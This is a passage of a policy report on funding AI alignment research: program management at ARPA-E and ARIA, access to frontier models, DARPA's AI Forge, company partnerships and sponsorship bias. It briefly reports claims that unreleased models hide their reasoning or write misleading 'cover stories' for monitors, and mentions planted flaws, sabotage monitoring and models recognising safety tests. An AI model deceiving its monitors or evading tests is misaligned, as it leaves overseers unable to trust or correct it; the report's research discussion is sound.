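Managers can also neglect their duties. The DOE Office of Inspector General found in *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) that ARPA-E had not always made the site visits required as part of its oversight of a rule on manufacturing in the United States. But auditors can verify that a visit took place much more easily than they can judge whether stopping a project was wise. If audits are the only check on managers, managers will learn to keep good records and avoid unusual decisions.

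Lowry reports that the National Academies' second review recommended performance measures that reward risk-taking. Managers could record, before each award, how likely they think the project is to succeed. After a few dozen awards, the agency could check whether about 20% of the projects rated at 20% succeeded. Four failures out of five projects would be a reason to blame the manager if the projects had been rated at 90%, but not if they had been rated at 20%.

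### How ARPA-E's managers change projects

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how managers handle ongoing projects. They found that managers often changed projects, especially project timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

The National Academies' first review, which used the two researchers' earlier analysis, found that the average award was $2.3 million. The average project gained $0.2 million and half a year while it was running, but these averages don't show how many projects shrank. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and for 17% this happened about once a year or more.

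ARPA-E managers rarely stopped a project altogether. The National Academies count 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%. In 2014 the agency's acting director gave a similar figure, 18 of 362, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. The eventual share was probably higher, because many of the 440 projects were probably still running. The National Academies describe all 440 as completed, but in the same chapter they count only 234 that had finished by the end of 2015. Dividing 25 by 234 gives 11%, which is probably too high, because terminated projects finish sooner and are overrepresented among the first to end.

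Managers rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Over all projects and quarters, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
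| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end, but a red rating often did not lead to termination. About a third of red projects improved by the next quarter, and some that were red for several quarters in a row recovered and ran to the end. Automatically stopping any project after two consecutive red quarters would have ended far more projects than were actually terminated. It might have stopped about a quarter of all projects, since 39% were red at least once and red was followed by red 66% of the time.

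Some of these recoveries may not have been real, because a manager can improve a project's rating by giving the team an easier milestone. ARPA-E's database did not record why milestones changed, and it missed some changes to targets and due dates. An alignment program can avoid this confusion by rating each project against both its original milestones and its current ones.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with budgets or timelines that managers had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size, so having less money or time doesn't fully explain the difference. Managers may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted good ones. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make research funding more productive. That is plausible, but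 nobody knows what the projects would have produced if managers had left them alone.

Strict rules for stopping suit some research better than others. The economist Gustavo Manso, cited by the National Academies, argues that rewarding short-term results and ending failures quickly can work well for improving a known technology, but that exploring a new one requires patience with early failure. In alignment, this supports firm go/no-go reviews for verified software and more patience with theorists. Go/no-go reviews may also reduce the share of funding that goes to academics. When Tony Tether made more use of them at DARPA in the 2000s, that share fell by half, as Azoulay and colleagues note. But Tether also moved the agency toward military applications, which may explain the fall.

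### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is an example of a whole program whose assumptions failed. David Dalrymple, its first director, set out the original thesis in early 2024. The program aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. For example, an AI system that balanced an electricity grid would have to prove that its plan kept the grid stable, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof before the plan took effect. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

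The £59 million program had three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding:** mathematical languages and software for describing a system and checking proofs about it.
- **Machine learning:** AI that could use those tools, with £18 million for a single nonprofit to develop it.
- **Applications:** demonstrations in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

Work on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams for the applications area (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). In June, it was looking for a founding team to lead the machine learning work (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

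In November 2025 ARIA described how it came to cancel the machine learning award. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, but it had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could drop the competition so close to the deadline. Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably not choose any of the teams. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

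In early 2026 ARIA also canceled the second phase of the applications area and turned toward cybersecurity. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA had assumed that developers might not release dangerous AI openly, and concluded that this was wrong. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can download and run without it. Ammann added in a new thesis in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

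ARIA moved the £18 million to the first area, now called tooling. A new call for software with machine-checked proofs opened in May 2026 and offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total. Their targets include both systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles so they can set harder goals as AI improves, and an independent red team attacks their software in every cycle.

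There is a good case that this was flexible management working as intended. If ARIA had made the £18 million award, it would have committed 31% of its budget to capabilities that general-purpose models were already acquiring. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. ARIA also kept its contracts with existing teams and put more money into tools that become more useful as models improve.

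A critic would reply that the planners of a program on the dangers of advanced AI should have expected AI to advance quickly. The first plan reserved almost a third of the budget for the work most likely to go out of date, and its wider aim needed an international agreement that ARIA couldn't bring about. Within two years, two of the three areas had failed to go ahead as planned. The program's goal has also changed from influencing how companies deploy powerful AI to mainly making society's software and infrastructure more secure. The new goal is worth funding, but any failed program can look successful if its managers can choose a new goal afterward. The eight new teams also have little more than a year before the program ends.

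ARIA was probably right to stop the award, given what it knew by late 2025, but it should not have had to rely on a chance remark to reach that decision. ARIA could have stated in its 2024 thesis what would make the machine learning work unnecessary, such as a general-purpose model proving half of a fixed set of test problems. Someone would then have been responsible for checking, and ARIA might have stopped the award before asking for full proposals. The main accounts of these decisions come from ARIA's own staff, so an independent reviewer might judge the decisions differently.

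The cancellation also harmed applicants. If five teams of four worked full-time on their proposals for three and a half months, they spent 70 person-months, or nearly six years, of specialist work. ARIA paid for that phase, but some people may have turned down other jobs in the hope of founding the new organization. Paying each team £100,000 for the cancellation would have cost £500,000, less than 3% of the money ARIA freed. The applications teams also lost the chance to compete for a second phase. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

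Under its current call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA may make no awards in a given round or may close the call early. Applicants who met the October 31, 2026 deadline were to receive a decision by November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. A funder that reserves the right to cancel should either keep its applications short or pay applicants to write them.

### Planning for models that keep improving

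METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
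|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, one ARIA work cycle | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 18 months, the longest design period at ARPA-E | 5 | 32-fold |
| 36 months, a typical ARPA-E project | 10 | About 1,000-fold |

The best public models in METR's study had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Five doublings before an ARPA-E-style program had chosen its teams would raise that to 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. Ten more during a three-year project would give a figure too large to mean much.

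The trend may not last that long, since a shortage of computing power or a deliberate slowdown could interrupt it. A model that can complete long software tasks may also still be poor at choosing research questions. But a program designer doesn't need to know the exact rate, because time horizons would grow 32-fold during a three-year project even if each doubling took twice as long.

Programs could respond by making awards shorter, but ARPA-E takes about three months to negotiate an award, so a team relying on six-month awards would spend much of its time negotiating the next one. It would also struggle to hire good engineers for such short periods. A program can instead promise a team two or three years of funding but agree on specific tasks for only six months at a time. If the manager ends the project, six months' notice gives the staff time to find other work. On a three-year, £2 million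 project, that notice costs about £330,000. Separate awards of a year or less make sense for work tied to one particular model.

Even the director of Safeguarded AI didn't think of stopping until a colleague suggested it, so a program should schedule regular reviews of whether to stop or redirect its projects. Every six months, the manager and an outside expert could check whether general-purpose models can already do a project's work, whether its test models still resemble current ones, and whether a company has begun paying for the same research. DARPA's AI Forge plans to update its research agenda at the same interval. The program should decide in advance how to respond to what the reviews find. For example, if an off-the-shelf model can prove most of a team's remaining theorems in a week, the team moves on to a larger system.

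Better models also help the researchers. If an AI agent writes in a day code that a team had expected to spend three months on, an ambitious milestone becomes easy. ARPA-E's managers sometimes make later milestones harder when a team meets its early ones comfortably, and managers of alignment programs will need to do this routinely.

Frequent reviews can keep a team from finishing anything difficult. Theorists should be able to continue for years unless their assumptions fail or another person or an AI system proves the result first.

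When choosing projects, a manager can ask whether the results would be worth more or less if models became ten times as capable. A proof checker would be worth more, because better models would produce more proofs to check. A model trained specifically to write proofs would probably be worth less, because general-purpose models would overtake it. Managers can often improve a project by shifting it toward work that will outlast current models. A hand-drawn map of one model's internal mechanisms goes out of date with that model, but researchers can run automated mapping software on the next one. Models may learn to recognize a fixed set of safety tests, so software that generates new tests will stay useful for longer.

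Research that will soon be out of date is still worth funding if someone will use it immediately. If researchers find a serious flaw in a current model within six weeks, the developer can fix it while people are still using the model. The developer would probably replace the model before a three-year grant to study it ended.

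## Obtaining access to frontier models and computing power

A team trying to find a flaw in a current model within six weeks needs access to it from the first day. Anyone can pay to query most released frontier models, but examining the internals of a closed model or retraining it requires the developer's permission. The funder also has to budget for computing power.

### What each level of access permits

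Researchers describe access as ranging from black-box (sending questions and reading the answers) to white-box (inspecting and changing anything inside the model). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes a middle level, grey-box, where outsiders see some of the model's internal calculations. Most outside testers get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

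| Access | What researchers can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Measure how often a model misbehaves | See what the model would do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off | Find out what the model could do if someone disabled its refusals and filters | Find the cause of a behavior inside the model |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the researchers' own examples) | Plant a hidden behavior, or test whether good behavior survives more training | See what the training changed |
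| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) | Find patterns that accompany false answers and, if they can edit the activations, test whether the patterns cause them | Run experiments the developer's interface doesn't support |
| Full weights (the trained parameters) | All of the above, without asking the developer | See how training produced a behavior |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) and data | Find out when a bad tendency appeared and what probably caused it | Repeat the training, unless they have a developer's budget |

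The developer also decides which models outsiders can study at each level, including models it has not released.

Small additions to a black-box interface can save researchers many queries. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing one "yes". If the developer also reports the probability the model gives to each possible next word, a single query is enough to measure how likely a "yes" is. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

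A developer can allow deeper experiments while keeping its model's parameters private. *Structured access* (2022) suggested that researchers send the developer a tool that automates their analysis, and that the developer run it and return the results. For example, a team might send a program that asks the model 1,000 questions, suppresses one pattern of activations and records which answers change. The developer would first check that the program can't copy out the parameters. However, researchers often find the right experiment only after trying several others, and each attempt would have to wait for another check.

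Training data is the hardest thing to get. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that outsiders may not need the data itself if they can learn where it came from, how the developer cleaned it and what it contains. This information would help answer broad questions, such as whether a model was trained on many stories about rogue AI, but it wouldn't let researchers trace a behavior to particular training examples.

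### What open-weight models can answer

Open-weight models give researchers everything in the table except the checkpoints and data, which developers usually withhold. These models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If the lag is the same for software tasks in general, METR's doubling time implies that closed models can handle tasks two to four times as long as open-weight models can.

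That gap hardly matters for many alignment questions. On open-weight models, a team can run tests like TrojAI's, in which researchers try to detect deliberately planted flaws. It can also compare ways of training a model to admit uncertainty, or check whether a monitor catches sabotage by a model of known ability. These experiments show whether a method works at all, and a method that fails on an open-weight model is probably not worth testing on a stronger one.

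Researchers can't use open-weight models to learn whether a particular closed model has a hidden flaw, because its developer trained it differently. Open-weight models are also poor evidence about behavior that appears only in more capable models, such as recognizing a well-disguised test. A team can get some warning that a method may fail on frontier models by testing it on several generations of open-weight models. If the method finds 90% of planted flaws in the oldest generation, 80% in the next and 65% in the newest, the funder should not assume that it works on frontier models.

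Open-weight releases also have the advantage of being permanent, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment on the identical model years later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to such releases because the developer can't later revoke access or update the safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. A government that restricted them for security reasons would also deprive outside alignment researchers of the models they can study most freely.

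### AI Forge

Access to frontier models and computing is a central part of DARPA's AI Forge program. The program originated in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attack). Eight AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies attended a workshop in January 2026, which led to an agenda of 15 research challenges, five for each theme. DARPA promised to revise this agenda every six months and to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models.

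On June 1, 2026, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute to its planned projects of up to a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. It also asked whether they had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days, since slow paperwork could use up much of a one-year project. Each university could send only one response, within three weeks, and DARPA received nearly 130.

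GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the call for proposals that followed. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the process, and a Governing Council makes the choices:

1. Each university submits one five-page proposal on one challenge.
2. The council invites some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day.
3. The council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

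The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, half the upper figure DARPA mentioned in June. But the cap covered only staff, travel and overhead. Applicants estimated their computing separately, with no fixed limit, so a project with heavy computing could still be worth $3 million. Separate budgets are a good idea because a team doesn't have to lose a researcher to run a larger experiment.

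GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The institutions are probably universities that expressed interest, not ones that have received anything, because their number is very close to the number of responses in June. The page is undated, so the first awards may have come later. For the second round, the organizers reduced the agenda to nine challenges and added a fourth theme, AI assurance. GovSignals said the next schedule would appear on October 23.

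The six-month revisions and separate computing budget suit a field that changes quickly. Other rules will keep good researchers out. A university with five strong groups can enter only one, so its administrators choose among them before any expert reads a proposal. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, whereas Britain's Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country. A year is also too short to recruit a doctoral student, so the program favors groups that already have people available.

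The promise of access to frontier models is vague. In the first round, applicants could ask for cloud computing and model credits. Cloud computing lets a team study an open-weight model in depth, but credits for a closed model ordinarily buy only queries. Queries are enough for one of the original challenges, which was to trace the cause of a failure without seeing inside the model, but most interpretability research needs the model's activations. DARPA could make the promise concrete by publishing which models each company in the forum will open to researchers and what level of access the company will give.

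### Other routes to models and computing

The Alignment Project offers computing power from Amazon Web Services and credits for querying models. The UK AI Security Institute decides each team's mix of cash, credits and expert help case by case. It has not published what each project received, so outsiders can't tell how much the credits helped. Credits are easy for a cloud company to donate, but they tie a team to one supplier, and theorists may not need them.

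National supercomputers such as Britain's Isambard-AI let researchers train and run models that a university could not afford to run on its own machines. A facility can also host the models itself. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes an American service that runs very large open-weight models for many researchers to share. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to the facility, which runs it on the model's internals and returns the results. The service doesn't include closed models, but its method closely resembles the 2022 proposal for developers to run outsiders' tools. A company could build something similar for its own models if it were willing to do the security work.

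Government testing institutes have the best-documented access to closed models. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. Britain's AI Security Institute tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models.

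Only the institutes' staff and their testing partners have this access, and it can be brief. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American center, since renamed, relies on voluntary agreements and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An institute could run experiments for outside alignment researchers if it had the developers' consent and enough staff. The American center has taken a step in this direction through a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study private data and models without copying them.

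Researchers get the deepest access by working inside a company, where they can use the model's parameters, the training records and the knowledge of the people who built it. The company could treat these visitors as a "clean team", the term *Frontier AI Auditing* uses for people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. These positions will always be few, and other scientists can't easily repeat the experiments. The company also has more influence over visitors' conclusions than over those of outside researchers.

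For most projects, open-weight models on rented or public computers are the best starting point because nobody can withdraw the models. A funder can then ask companies for access only for experiments that need a closed model.

### Terms to settle before making awards

A funder should have a written access agreement with a company before announcing it as a partner, which is when the funder has the most leverage. The agreement needs to be specific, because a promise of "appropriate" access could mean almost anything. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses that word for the access companies owe outside evaluators, without specifying what it means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make it specific, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A funder could write one of these levels into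 its contracts.

The length of access matters more for research than for testing before a release. Charnock and colleagues surveyed current practice and found that evaluators had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days. An alignment team may need the same model for a year or more, because changing models halfway through makes earlier and later results hard to compare. Companies often withdraw older models, so the agreement should require at least six months' notice before a withdrawal. It should also require the company to keep the model available to the team, and to anyone checking the team's results, for a year after publication. If the company considers that too expensive, it could deposit a copy with a government institute.

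Companies' worries about security are reasonable. A researcher who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and that information would help criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of each visitor's activity, and access limited to what the task requires. These take staff time at the company, so a funder could pay for a liaison there to handle requests from all the teams it funds. The funder should also match the protection to the risk, since a team that sends a model 10,000 ordinary questions about honesty doesn't need to work in a secure room.

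Good-faith testing needs legal protection because it can look like abuse. A red team that tries to make a model help with a crime may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the team's account or sue. The agreement should list the tests the company permits, commit the company to taking no legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and name someone who can restore a suspended account within a day. The company's promise doesn't bind anyone else, so tests should not involve other people's systems.

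A company should be able to protect its secrets without being able to suppress a result. The funder could give the company 30 days to mark trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and up to 90 more to fix a serious flaw before publication. The team would then publish, with an independent reviewer settling disputes over what to remove. Without a deadline, a company could delay a paper on a model's flaws until that model is no longer in use.

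### Models that companies keep internal

These terms help only with models that a company agrees to show. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

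Companies keep some models unreleased for reasons other than danger. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

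Whatever a company's reason for holding a model back, public researchers would be studying models several months behind the ones whose behavior worries the companies' own staff. Methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning could look reliable on public models but fail on internal ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company may let such a model write code and run experiments, which carries risks even without a public release.

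To narrow the gap, a funder could ask companies to run funded teams' finished methods on internal models and publish the scores, which would reveal little about the models. A government institute that already tests unreleased models could supervise these runs, so that nobody has to trust the company's report. The US center can test models in classified settings, which may persuade companies to share more but could prevent researchers from publishing what they find.

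Companies could also give vetted alignment researchers early access to models they are not ready to sell. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for its Astra model, limiting the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. None of this would work with a company that refuses, so a government that considers the gap dangerous would have to require access by law.

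### What one project costs

Suppose an interpretability team works for a year on a large open-weight model and checks some of its results on a closed one. The team employs two postdoctoral researchers, two doctoral students and an engineer, and pays for a fifth of a professor's time. It needs 96,000 chip-hours to run the open-weight model and 20,000 to train 40 test versions with planted flaws. The figures below are illustrative and assume that an hour on one AI chip costs $3.

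| | No AI agents | Agents, same number of experiments | Agents, four times as many experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, researchers and students | $560,000 | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Engineer | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Running the open-weight model | $288,000 | $288,000 | $1,152,000 |
| Training the test versions | $60,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Queries to the closed model | $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
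| AI agents | $0 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | $1,168,000 | $968,000 | $2,192,000 |
| Share spent on computing and AI | 32% | 42% | 74% |

Without AI agents, staff cost about twice as much as computing. If agents write the code and run the experiments, the team can do without the engineer and save $200,000. But it will probably want to run more experiments instead, because its own time no longer limits the number. If it runs four times as many, computing and AI take up nearly three-quarters of the budget. A funder that sets aside a fixed 30% for computing would leave this team without enough computing for its agents to run many experiments.

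People still have to check the results. If the original plan had 400 experiments and each takes two hours to review, reviewing four times as many would take 3,200 hours, or about two of the example's four researchers working full-time. Some agents also produce convincing mistakes, so a team that reviews less to save time may publish more errors along with more results.

Funders can handle the uncertainty by awarding money for staff for the whole project and releasing money for computing in stages. The team in the example could start with $400,000 for computing and AI, and receive more once it shows that its agents' experiments are sound. The funder could buy computing for all its teams together and move unused hours between them. It should let teams spend credits on agents as well as on the models they are studying, and let them switch suppliers when a better agent appears.

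Alignment researchers at companies that keep their best models internal can use agents that outsiders can't buy, so a public team may work more slowly than they do even when it has the better idea. Early access to a stronger agent could help the team more than a larger grant. But it would make the team dependent on a company whose models it is supposed to test, so the team should repeat its most important analyses with an agent from a different developer.

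## Working with AI companies and other partners

Besides models and computing, public programs may need AI companies to provide money, engineers and records of how their systems fail in use, and to put research results into products. Each of these contributions gives a company some influence over research that may reflect badly on it.

| What a company brings | How it helps | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
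| Money and computing credits | The program can fund more projects | Program staff may avoid topics that would annoy a donor they hope will give again |
| Staff | Researchers learn how developers build and train current models | People on loan may favor their employer's methods |
| Knowledge of real failures | Teams can study faults that users have met | The company chooses which faults to disclose, and may ask for secrecy |
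| Adoption of results | The research changes systems that people use | Teams may drop methods that would make a product slower or dearer |

Knowledge of real failures is the hardest of these to get elsewhere. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a company with a million conversations a day will see it about ten times a day, while a university team may never see it. But if a company discloses only the faults it has already fixed, public researchers will end up working on solved problems.

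### Who decides at the Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project takes support from companies whose models its researchers may study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the £27 million fund for 60 projects. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The announcements don't include amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the rules for the first round. An assessment panel made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" decided. The institute did not name the members of either panel in its guidance. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could possibly have influenced awards, though this doesn't show that any company did.

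Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, while OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI writes that its grant only let the fund pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since full proposals were due four months before OpenAI announced the gift. A second round would not have the same protection from donor influence, because staff would know who had paid for the first and might hope for another gift.

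Researchers funded by the Alignment Project own what they invent. The project gets a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others, so it could let companies use the results without a separate negotiation. The publication terms are much vaguer. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the AI Security Institute said it would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder first. The funding agreement is usually not negotiable, so a team could spend weeks on a full proposal before learning that one of the backers wanted limits on what it published.

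### SEMATECH and what rivals will share

In 1987, as American chip makers were losing ground to Japan, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a manufacturing research consortium. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the federal government matched their money with $100 million a year for five years, paid through DARPA. Members also lent their engineers. By September 1989, 181 people from member companies were working there, typically for two years, according to *Federal Research* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

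SEMATECH's members had planned to develop advanced manufacturing methods together in a shared factory, but they held back. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that they spent far more on their own manufacturing research than SEMATECH did and would not commit their best engineers to the consortium. A company with a better process can make chips more cheaply than its rivals, and it loses that advantage if it shares the process.

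Manufacturing equipment was easier to share. Chip makers bought much of it from outside suppliers, so a more reliable machine helped every member without any of them losing an advantage. American suppliers were also in trouble. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American companies. SEMATECH then moved money to the suppliers, and by 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Once members began talking, they also found that they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with the same problems.

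GAO judged that SEMATECH had worked well overall. SEMATECH was on schedule to show by the end of 1992 that a factory could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment. Of the 26 suppliers GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with member companies had improved. But SEMATECH had promised to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing, and the industry was only about to match Japan on equipment, with higher costs per chip.

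Some companies were unhappy with SEMATECH's terms. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million, which kept out many small firms. At first, SEMATECH also made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help, although taxpayers had paid half the cost. It suspended that rule in late 1991 after heavy criticism. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing processes to giving equipment companies cash.

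Economists disagree about whether the semiconductor consortium Sematech needed public money. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared research spending at 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, six of which had been members. It estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year across the members in the data.

Lower spending could be a benefit if the consortium eliminated duplicate work. If ten companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, a consortium that tests it once and shares the results cuts spending from $100 million to $10 million without any company learning less. But Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have a strong incentive to pay for such savings themselves. A subsidy is easier to justify when it gets companies to do research that also benefits their rivals, and Irwin and Klenow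 would have expected that to raise members' spending.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious errors in that study. One estimate, a research cut equal to 1.04% of sales, should have been about 0.01%, and 12 of the 71 companies did not make chips. After correcting the errors and adding more companies and years, they still found signs that members had cut their research, but the estimates were unstable and very imprecise. They also rejected the argument against a subsidy, because sharing the cost of early work may make worthwhile later projects that were too expensive for any one company, and so can increase research as well as reduce it.

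The strongest evidence in SEMATECH's favor is that its members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before, so they evidently found it valuable. That doesn't show that the federal funding was worth what it cost taxpayers, or that the members would have started SEMATECH without it.

AI companies will probably share software for running dangerous tests in isolation, collections of known attacks and a common way to report incidents, because they all need these things and few of them win customers by having a better version. They are much less likely to share how they train their models. Exclusive early access, which SEMATECH used to reward its members, would be a bad idea for safety methods, because the companies left out may be the ones that most need them.

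Governments should be careful about following another part of the precedent, GAO's conclusion that companies should lead such a consortium and pay at least half the cost because they know their own needs best. That makes sense when the purpose is to help an industry compete. But an alignment program also has to check companies' claims about their products, and companies that led it would decide how closely anyone examined them. A government could let companies lead a consortium on shared tools while keeping control of the research that tests their models.

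A funding agency can set conditions before it pays. In 1988 DARPA doubted SEMATECH's first plan, which would have spent more than 80% of the budget in-house. Before releasing any money, the agency got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of the budget on outside research.

### Whether sponsors change the findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that examined studies of drugs and medical devices. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the manufacturer's product worked.

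Manufacturers may sponsor more studies of products they already expect to succeed, which would account for some of the gap. But sponsored studies were also 17% less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results, which better products can't explain. The usual checks of a study's methods did not explain the difference in results, and Lundh and colleagues suspect a bias that those checks miss.

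Sponsors can influence a study without falsifying anything. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the reviewers noted, including how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyze the data and choose which results to report. An AI company that paid for a test of its own monitoring software could similarly suggest comparing the software with a weak rival, supply a model whose sabotage is easy to spot, and encourage the team to publish only the best of five experiments.

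The medical results apply most directly when a company pays for research on its own model or safeguard, and much less to a theorist whose proof anyone can check. A program can therefore accept company money for theory with few conditions, but should use only public or philanthropic money to test a donor's product. Teams running these tests should register their question and planned analysis before they see any data.

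### AICRAFT and military money

Contractors and military agencies can raise similar problems. In 2026 DARPA funded a pilot called AICRAFT, run by AE Studio, a company that supplies engineering teams. AE Studio believed that alignment researchers had more ideas than they had engineers to test. It planned to choose six researchers and lend each a team for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about four hours in total and receive $1,000, while the engineers would work at least 60 hours.

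This is an inexpensive way to try a risky idea, and it suits researchers without staff. The minimum for all six projects together is 360 hours, or nine weeks of work for one engineer. That may be enough to show that a simple idea fails, but not to test a promising one thoroughly. The most promising pilot could get three more months.

AE Studio chose the proposals, supplied the engineers, reported the results and recommended pilots for DARPA to extend. An extension would mean more work for AE Studio, so it had a reason to judge the pilots generously. DARPA could have reduced this conflict of interest by having someone else choose the proposals or review the reports.

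Potential applicants asked whether the researcher, AE Studio or the government would own the results, and what they would have to do to publish them. They also asked whether they would receive the data and code. The call for applications did not cover these points. AE Studio promised each researcher a final report but did not commit to publishing it. Unless those reports become public, other funders can't learn from the pilot whether two weeks is long enough.

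One critic also responded to the call by objecting to military sponsorship, arguing that armed forces are the most dangerous users of AI because they want some systems to be harmful by design. On this view, a weapon that reliably obeys a military is well aligned but not safe, and safety researchers should not help build one.

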